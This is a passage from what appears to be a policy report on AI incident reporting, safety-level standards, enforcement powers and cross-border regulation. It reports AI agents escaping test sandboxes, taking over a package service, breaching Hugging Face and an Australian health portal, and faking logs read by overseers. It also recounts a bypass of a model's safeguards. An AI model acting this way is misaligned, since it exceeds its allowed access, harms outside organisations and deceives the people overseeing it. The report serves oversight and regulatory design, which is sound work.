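If Congress made these definitions binding, developers would have to report escapes like those in May and breaches like the one in July.

### Notice within a day and the power to act on it

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security* (Ortega, March 2025) sets out a three-phase regime that draws on the incident rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Ortega is a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models.

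Before release, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. A high-level claim, such as "the model can't enable a major cyberattack", rests on narrower claims that each need evidence. Any event that weakens one of the claims is an incident. This includes near misses, because an event can disprove a claim without hurting anyone.

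The developer must then notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency can coordinate an emergency response. The agency then investigates, with extensive access to the model and some access to its internal workings. It can also order every relevant developer to improve its security, including those that had no incident. That last power is the most valuable part of the plan. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in a shared package service, and a regulator could have warned other developers with similar services before their own agents found the weakness.

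The proposal applies only to systems that the public can already use, so it would have missed the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use. Letting developers write the claims they will later report against also weakens the proposal, because a vague case is harder to contradict. A careful developer would therefore have to report more incidents than a careless one.

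A safety level standard could itself set the claims that developers report against. If a level requires a test environment with no route to the internet, any internet connection from that environment shows the safeguard has failed, and the developer must report it. All developers at that level would report against the same list of claims.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief starts from what went wrong in 2026. It recommends that governments:

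1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly;
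7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The other recommendations depend on the ones about tracing and data. If OpenAI's agents had carried an identifier that Hugging Face could look up, the two companies could have talked days earlier. Investigators also need logs that the agents could not alter, since METR found that some of OpenAI's logs had been faked before anyone read them.

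Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting trigger on how much the government could learn from an event. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber ability, and security failures would all qualify. They would let an agency adjust the list as some events become familiar. Most incidents would have relaxed deadlines, with a brief notice followed later by a detailed report, so that staff can deal with the problem first. Ziosi also lists getting enough information about serious incidents among the problems California still has to solve.

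OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 before it became law, also asked the state to strengthen it in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier, stricter bill vetoed by Governor Newsom in 2024 would have covered the breach.

### A trigger for escapes without harm

A clause along these lines would catch an escape before it hurt anyone:

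> A developer must report any event in which one of its models, during training, testing, internal use or public use, does any of the following without authorization: (a) connects to or acts on a system outside the boundary the developer intended for it; (b) disables, evades or takes control of a safeguard, or falsifies a record that staff use to monitor it; or (c) copies model weights to a place the developer has not approved. The duty applies even if no one is harmed. It does not apply to behaviour that the developer designed a test to elicit, if the behaviour stays inside the test environment. The developer must send a short notice within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that such an event has occurred, or within 24 hours if the model has reached a system that belongs to someone else.

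The word "intended" in (a) was included because of Anthropic's four incidents, in which the test environments were connected to the open internet by mistake. Without that word, a developer could argue that the models never crossed the boundary it had actually built. The visa applications would also count under (a), because the agents were supposed to use practice forms. At OpenAI, the internet connections in May fall under (a), and the takeover of the package service falls under (b).

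A planned test of whether a model can break out of an inner sandbox would be exempt from reporting as long as an outer sandbox contained the model. The exemption would not cover anything that happened outside the test environment. Under California's exemption, a developer might argue that the purpose of the test excuses whatever happened in it.

The clause would miss some failures in which no model does anything unusual, such as when Anthropic's weapons classifiers were switched off for contractors for 11 months. A standard would need a separate duty to report any required safeguard that is missing or broken. The clause also doesn't cover people who steal weights, and the law should cover theft even if no one has been injured.

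### Too many trivial reports

A broad reporting trigger could send a small office more reports than it can review. Models constantly attempt forbidden actions during training, and most attempts fail. If developers had to report each blocked connection separately, they would send millions of reports, and the important ones would be hard to find.

Aviation has dealt with large numbers of minor reports for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers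 and others send it roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year. Analysts screen them, issue alerts about urgent hazards and put the rest in a database that anyone can search.

AI escapes are unlikely to generate as many reports as the aviation system receives, which is about 400 each working day. Some researchers guess that there were thousands of escapes over the summer of 2026. If there had been 3,000 in three months, an office would have received about 46 reports each working day. Three analysts could screen these if each handled 20 short notices a day. Blocked attempts could go into a monthly table, with hundreds of similar attempts in one training run counted as a single entry.

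Reports of trivial incidents can still be useful in bulk. Hoefer argues that near misses show which controls fail repeatedly and which behaviours tend to occur together. An analyst who had seen similar notes from two other companies might have recognised the significance of the notes that OpenAI's agents left in May, which OpenAI missed.

### Legal exposure and candour

A good incident report states what failed, when engineers knew about it and which precautions they had skipped. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information.

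OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed details of the company's security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16, CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that Bonta had sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. The lawsuit may well be justified, but it also gives other developers' lawyers a reason to advise against disclosing incidents when the law doesn't require it.

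Arnold and Llerena observe that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. This is an argument for compulsory reporting, which removes the advantage of staying silent, although companies can still disclose as little as possible in their reports.

Aviation encourages fuller reports by limiting how the regulator can use them. NASA removes names before it shares anything, and the FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. Anonymity would protect AI developers much less, because there are only about five frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots, and most readers could guess which one had written a report about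 a new model. Individual engineers might benefit more than their companies from a confidential channel.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, has a protection better suited to companies. It keeps the report itself out of court and stops regulators from taking enforcement action based on information they obtained only through the report. A victim can still sue and prove the same facts from emails, logs and witnesses. If a company does not report and the government has to issue a subpoena, the information it hands over loses much of this protection, which gives companies a reason not to wait. The EU offers weaker protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

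GovAI's safe harbour could combine the two American approaches. A developer that promptly and fully reported an escape that caused no harm would face no penalty for it, provided the developer fixed the cause. The protection would end if the developer hid facts or let the same failure happen again, and it would never reduce what the developer owed to a victim. OpenAI could then have reported the May connections at little legal risk, and Hugging Face would have kept every claim arising from the July incident.

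### Security details in the wrong hands

Incident reports can describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet. A state office holding reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies, and a careless public release could show criminals how the agents got in.

Existing laws in both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, and California's developers file theirs through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. When California sends a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the copy of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack.

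Secrecy can also do harm, because nobody else is warned when a report stays in one office. Arnold and Llerena want the federal government and close allies to receive what the states learn, since state agencies often lack the expertise to judge national security threats. They note that the EU's AI Act already permits exchanging confidential information with non-EU countries under suitable agreements.

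A developer could report an incident in two parts. The first would give the date, the model, the boundary it crossed and whether anyone outside was affected, which is enough for a regulator to decide how to respond. The second would contain the technical details of any unfixed flaw and go separately to a secure federal system and the maker of the faulty software. Once the maker had released a fix, the regulator could publish an account for other developers. Descriptions of failures can be useful without naming those involved, as aviation's public database has shown for decades.

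### A definition that works from the first day

The 2022 cyber law also shows how leaving key definitions to an agency can delay reporting. The law requires critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to define which companies and incidents were covered, and the duty could not begin until CISA had finished. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, and many of them objected to its breadth. Four years after the law passed, the definitions were still unsettled, and a compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions describes the deadlines as proposed.

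SB 53 has the opposite problem. Its definition applied from the day the law took effect, but it was too narrow for the first major test, and the Office of Emergency Services can't widen it. A law on AI incidents could avoid both problems by putting a usable definition in the statute and letting an agency amend it after public consultation. The statutory definition would apply until the agency changed it.

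## What gives the levels force

A regulator that learns of a missing safeguard needs a way to make the developer add it. As of early December 2026, no law sets national safety levels, so no developer can face a penalty for falling short of one. But existing laws and several proposals contain most of the powers a level standard would need.

| Consequence | Where it appears | What the authority must show |
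|---|---|---|
| Fine | EU AI Act | An intentional or negligent breach |
| Fine | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | A breach of the law, which in California includes departing from one's own safety framework |
| Order to reduce a risk | EU AI Act | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
| Withdrawal from the market | EU AI Act | That the step is necessary and appropriate |
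| Temporary ban | EU procedural rules | Urgency and initial evidence of a breach |
| Refusal of release | Bipartisan Senate draft | That the model is unsafe, by a test still undecided |
| Emergency shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill | That the system can cause catastrophic harm |
| Damages | Ordinary negligence law | Carelessness that caused the harm |
| Loss of government contracts | US defence procurement | That the supplier is a supply chain risk |

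### Fines

The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

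The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the act's rules, giving false or incomplete information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing access to a model. A developer that refuses access risks the full fine even if its model is safe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

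American state fines are much smaller than European ones. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01 per cent of revenue, and the European maximum is about 300 times as high.

Suppose the developer with a turnover of €10 billion could save €50 million by leaving out a safeguard. Even with a fine at the European maximum, it could expect to profit from doing so unless the chance of being fined were above one in six. A single $1 million fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain. Regular inspections make a large fine more likely and therefore more effective, but they can't make a fine effective if it is smaller than the cost of complying.

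### Correction and withdrawal in the EU

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds details that any national inspector would want. Access can extend to the model weights, the computers that host them, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the inspectors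 do.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer take steps to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission requests measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is the harshest measure but has the vaguest condition, which is only that the step be necessary and appropriate. If the developer offers adequate commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

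The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The regulation sets no maximum length for such a ban. Safety levels would make the breach easier to establish. An inspector could show within hours that a required classifier was not running, whereas a dispute over whether a developer's risk assessment was good enough might take months.

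A fine takes longer than a temporary ban. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Commission normally has five years from the breach to decide. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court. A fine punishes the developer and warns others, but the temporary ban is the only one of these powers quick enough for a model that is already causing harm.

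### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's escapes led to the EU's first large enforcement case. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

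Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

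The case may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and the escapes happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the act extends that far. If they are right, the strongest enforcement powers now in effect do not cover the activity that caused the breaches. A national standard could avoid this problem by stating that its duties begin during training.

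The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on a much older law against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

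Consumer protection law is most useful against a developer that advertises a safeguard and does not run it. A developer that promises nothing is harder to pursue, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their safety claims vague. A safety level standard could remove that reason by requiring every developer to state its model's level in public. A false statement would be a clear case of deception. For a first offence, however, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and can seek civil fines only if the company breaks that order.

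### Blocking a release and shutting a model down

The Senate draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan adds that the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, and that the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have. A Senate aide and a lobbyist described a related idea in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. With safety levels, the secretary and the developer would know beforehand what that proof had to contain.

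The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on July 23, 2026, covers models already in use, which blocking a release can't stop. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, but would first have to consult the heads of the Commerce Department and of national intelligence. The bill would also make companies keep forensic evidence and report incidents, according to Stan's *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (2026).

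The bill refers to a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The Hugging Face breach fits that description, but so would an agent mistakenly deleting a customer's files, which is not a national emergency. The requirement of catastrophic harm narrows the power to order a shutdown, and a level standard could narrow it further by reserving such orders for models at the upper levels.

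A shutdown order also assumes that the developer knows where every copy of the model is. OpenAI did not know this when it shut down its research model in July. If thieves have copied the weights, or the developer has published them, the order will not stop those copies.

### Damages and government contracts

Someone harmed by a model can already sue its developer for negligence, but must show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Safety levels would make carelessness easier to prove, because in many US states breaking a safety law can establish it. The threat of damages is weakest when the victim can't identify the attacker or, as in some of Anthropic's cases, doesn't notice the attack.

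The Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal would make developers liable for harm from stolen copies of their models. That would give them a strong financial reason to protect the weights. It might also bankrupt a developer that had met every security requirement but still had its weights stolen by a foreign intelligence service.

Governments can also stop buying from a developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), this followed Anthropic's attempt to limit how its models would be used. The Pentagon was therefore punishing a developer for wanting more restrictions. Under a level standard, a developer should lose contracts only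 after an examiner has found that a required safeguard is missing. Otherwise, the government could threaten to cancel contracts to get safeguards removed.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the treasury secretary, according to Rasser.

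At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the department sent it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

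Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also interrupts harmless coding requests more often.

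Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was small. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, and Rasser noted in late July that the details of Amazon's claims were still unclear. The government also had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public the same abilities.

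The order's legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model and reads the answer. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

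The Commerce Department acted under a law not written for this purpose. It did not have to show that Anthropic had broken a safety rule, that the bypass gave attackers new abilities, or that a smaller step would fail. Under the EU's emergency power, the Commission would have needed initial evidence of an infringement. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent and "grounded in technical facts". It warned that the standard applied in June would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can prevent every narrow bypass.

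### Steps short of a shutdown

Rasser proposes a security review agency with its own legal authority for emergency measures in proportion to the problem. A safety level standard could give such an agency a fixed series of responses:

1. For a missing report or record, a fine.
2. For a missing or faulty safeguard with no sign of misuse, an order to repair it by a set date, with the affected function switched off until then.
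3. For an escape, or a bypass that gives attackers substantial help, a halt to that kind of test or use until an examiner confirms the repair.
4. For a model that its developer can't contain, an immediate shutdown of every copy the developer controls.

Officials would also need a way to judge how serious a bypass is. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed scoring each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. An agency could have disclosed the technique to Anthropic on June 12 and ordered it to send cybersecurity requests to an older model during the repair, which would have let users keep the rest of the product. Anthropic now does something similar, sending the requests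 that Fable 5's classifiers block to Claude Opus 4.8.

Graded enforcement steps are dangerous if officials have to try them in order. A bypass that unlocked all of a model's hacking abilities could do great damage within hours, so an agency should be able to order a shutdown at once. To limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown, the order could expire after a week unless the agency defended its evidence before a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary.

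### Rules that fall behind

The most practical objection to binding levels is that AI changes faster than legislatures act. California's compute threshold was out of date within about a year. Anthropic dropped its numbered levels in less than three years, while a government might have kept them for decades.

A legislature can reduce the problem by letting an agency revise the thresholds and tests. But making a policy easy to change also makes it easy to weaken, as Anthropic's revisions of its own thresholds showed. A public agency would have to explain such changes before making them, which is worth some delay.

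### Small firms and foreign rivals

Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A basic $600,000 audit would cost 0.12 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 12 per cent for one that earns $5 million. The EU's fines also weigh most on small companies. The €15 million maximum is three-quarters of a year's turnover for a developer with a turnover of €20 million, although the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate.

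Few small companies train models near the frontier, so a high threshold for testing would spare most of them. A government could lower costs for the rest, without exempting them from the safeguards, by charging audit fees in proportion to revenue or running the tests itself.

Conflicting rules raise costs further. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) responded to Senator Cantwell's framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. Londono accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The point about cost is fair, since a developer might have to report one escape to several offices under different definitions and deadlines. But it supports having one set of rules and has little bearing on how strict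 those rules should be.

Critics also object that a national standard would burden domestic developers but not their foreign rivals. The EU avoids part of this problem by applying its rules to any company that offers a model on its market, but no country can easily control a model trained abroad that its citizens download.

The objection about foreign competition is stronger against some safeguards than others. Checking that a test environment is isolated takes days and protects people from a domestic developer's mistakes, whatever other countries do. Strong security for model weights even helps a country compete, because it stops rivals from stealing the results of its research. The objection is much stronger against rules that delay a model for months, such as a limit on the speed of development. A government considering such rules would need some agreement with other countries or a comfortable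 lead over them.

### Large developers as authors of the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed federal rules for their own industry, and critics worry that large developers will favour requirements they already meet and their competitors do not.

This worry motivated the September 2026 letter to the US Senate that the Future of Life Institute signed. The 20 organisations behind it ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They wanted the government rather than AI companies to set the standards, arguing that technology companies had repeatedly shown they could not be trusted to write safety rules for their own products. Unlike Londono, they wanted states to be free to go beyond the federal rules.

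Having the government write the levels does not by itself prevent industry influence, because officials would still need the companies' data and expertise. Rasser replies that having no proper agency is worse. In June, one company's private report about another company's product led within about a day to a worldwide shutdown, and nobody outside could check the claim. An agency with its own testers could have checked it. Such an agency would be harder to influence if it also had to publish its contacts with developers and its reasons for each change to the levels, and if its senior staff could not move straight into jobs at the companies they had supervised.

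## Using one scale across different national systems

A national agency can enforce its levels only on developers subject to its law, but AI agents cross borders easily. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in training broke into a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A common scale would at least have given both countries the same definition of the event and the same reporting rule.

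Biosafety is a precedent. Many countries have used similar laboratory levels for decades, but the World Health Organization (WHO) moved away from them in 2020.

### How WHO replaced its fixed levels

The third edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2004) used four biosafety levels much like the American ones. It left each country to sort organisms into risk groups, taking account of local conditions such as the availability of vaccines and treatment. Two countries could therefore put the same microbe in different groups without either being wrong.

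The fourth edition, from December 2020, starts with a risk assessment instead. A laboratory gathers information about the organism, procedure, staff and equipment. It judges how likely an accident is and how serious the consequences would be, chooses precautions to match, and reviews them regularly. Most work needs only "core requirements". Riskier work needs "heightened control measures", which the laboratory selects to suit the particular risk, and a small amount of work needs "maximum containment measures".

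WHO wanted laboratories to stop choosing their biosafety level solely by an organism's risk group. It also wanted poorer countries to be able to choose precautions they could afford and maintain.

The new approach fits local risks better, but it makes laboratories harder to compare. A foreign scientist who hears "BSL-3" can expect inward airflow and two sets of doors. "Heightened control measures" might include both, or neither, so the scientist has to read the risk assessment. Many national rules have kept numbered levels, so laboratories in different countries now use two sets of terms for similar precautions. The US manual's sixth edition, published in the same year, still has four levels, and EU law on protecting workers from biological agents still uses numbered containment levels.

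Countries had never classified organisms or inspected laboratories in exactly the same way, which limits the loss. WHO also kept a common method of assessing risk and a common minimum set of safeguards. An international AI scale could include both and let governments choose the extra safeguards for more dangerous models.

### Different kinds of law

A level has legal force only if a country's law provides for one. The table shows how much the starting points differ.

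| Jurisdiction | Main instrument for frontier AI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A statute, with a voluntary code of practice | In force |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | No frontier AI statute; the government rejects calls for one |
| South Korea | A framework act and a decree | In force since January 2026; lawmakers have proposed amendments |
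| Australia | Planned law and regulator | Announced in November; laws due by early 2027 |
| Japan | An act to promote AI, passed in 2025 | Government guidance, without fines |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools | No general AI statute |
| China | Rules for AI services offered to the public | Security assessment before launch for many services |
| United States | State laws and voluntary federal practices | No federal frontier AI statute |

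The EU's AI Act has a single category for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Its code of practice asks each developer to define its own tiers of risk within that category. A later version of the code could replace those tiers with a common scale without a new statute, but the scale would bind only the developers that sign the code.

South Korea's safety duty applies only to systems that meet three conditions. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) lists them as training compute above the legal threshold, the use of state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The operator must assess and reduce the risks, monitor for accidents and send the results to the science minister. A dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold fails the first condition, so a scale based on abilities would not fit the present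 rule.

*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) counted nine bills to amend the act between June 22 and August 3. One would give South Korea a legal basis for assigning levels by letting the government designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make operators set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance. In early August, seven of the nine were with a committee and two were open for public comment.

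Australia could write a scale into its law from the beginning. Under a plan Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on November 10, a new regulator would enforce safety and security standards with significant penalties. Developers would have to accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* gives early 2027 as the target for developing the laws. The government has not yet decided which models the laws will cover.

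Japan's 2025 act lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and issue guidance, but imposes no fines. A Japanese safety level would be advisory unless parliament changed the law. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and on AI Verify, a set of testing tools that the government helped develop, so it could adopt the same tests as other countries sooner than it could make the same safeguards mandatory.

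Since 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The rules are binding, but they deal largely with content and exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an internal model that escaped during a test. A Chinese approval and a European finding of compliance therefore show different things, even about the same model.

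### State laws in the United States

The United States has the same problem within its own borders. California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Ziosi notes, but only Illinois requires an audit, and New York requires incident reports sooner than California does. Congress would have to decide whether a federal scale replaces these laws or adds to them.

Congress has been reluctant to remove state laws without a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

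Overriding state law with federal law makes the most sense for safeguards that a developer can't vary from state to state. A company trains one model for the whole country and keeps the weights in a few places. If Illinois alone required protection against foreign intelligence services, the developer would have to provide it everywhere, and one state's legislature would set national policy. Foreign governments would also find it easier to compare their levels with one American scale than with several.

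Congress might leave a gap by cancelling state duties before federal ones replace them. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect only after 18 months. If it overrode state law on the day of signing, developers might have no legal duty to report an escape during that time. A federal law without compulsory audits could also end the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

States are useful testing grounds too. California found in 2026 that its definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow, and other legislatures can now avoid the same mistake. Ziosi expects California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy. Congress would lose that source of evidence if it barred states from setting stricter rules.

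A federal law could therefore fix the definitions of the levels and the form for incident reports, but set the safeguards only as a minimum. A model's level would be the same in every state, and Illinois could still require an audit. Each state duty would lapse only when a federal duty of the same kind took effect. Developers would still face some differences between states, but they could classify a model once and send the same report to every office. If a stricter state rule proved harmful, Congress could override that rule alone.

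### Countries without frontier developers

Most leading developers are based in the United States or China. Other governments have more control over the sale of a model than over its development, and people in the United Kingdom have interpreted that fact in very different ways.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law on December 6, 2026. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his view that Britain can't slow the most advanced AI through domestic legislation. He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He feared that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a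 new regulator.

*AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英* (진, 2026) adds that Reynolds thought a law might be out of date by the time it was finished. The government had spoken of "appropriate legislation" in 2024, but this year's King's Speech, which lists its planned laws, included no such legislation. Parliament's human rights committee had called in September for a single independent overseer with a basis in law. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, wants testing before release to become normal.

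The fear of losing access has some basis. Meta withheld multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. But a country can lose access without passing a law. Britain lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, when a US order led the company to switch them off worldwide.

The institute's early access already depends on diplomacy. In October, AI minister Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to keep that access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The institute was then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal duty might disrupt this arrangement, but without one, a developer or the US government could end it at any time.

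Reynolds is right that a British law could not stop a training run in California. But it could set conditions for selling the resulting model in Britain, as Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has argued. Drug regulators similarly inspect factories abroad and refuse imports from those that fail.

The British government has also sought some powers over AI through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a clause from October would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an October 19 amendment, probably the same clause, in more modest terms. In that account, the amendment would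 help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and further regulations would follow after consultation. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that ministers were separately considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The government is therefore less hands-off than Reynolds's remarks suggest. But powers designed for cybersecurity would be an awkward basis for safety levels that also cover biological weapons.

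Australia plans to use market access more directly, by applying its standards to every frontier AI company operating in the country and requiring security controls throughout development. OpenAI, which is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, would have to comply. A foreign developer with no business in Australia would not, even though its agents could break into an Australian website just as easily.

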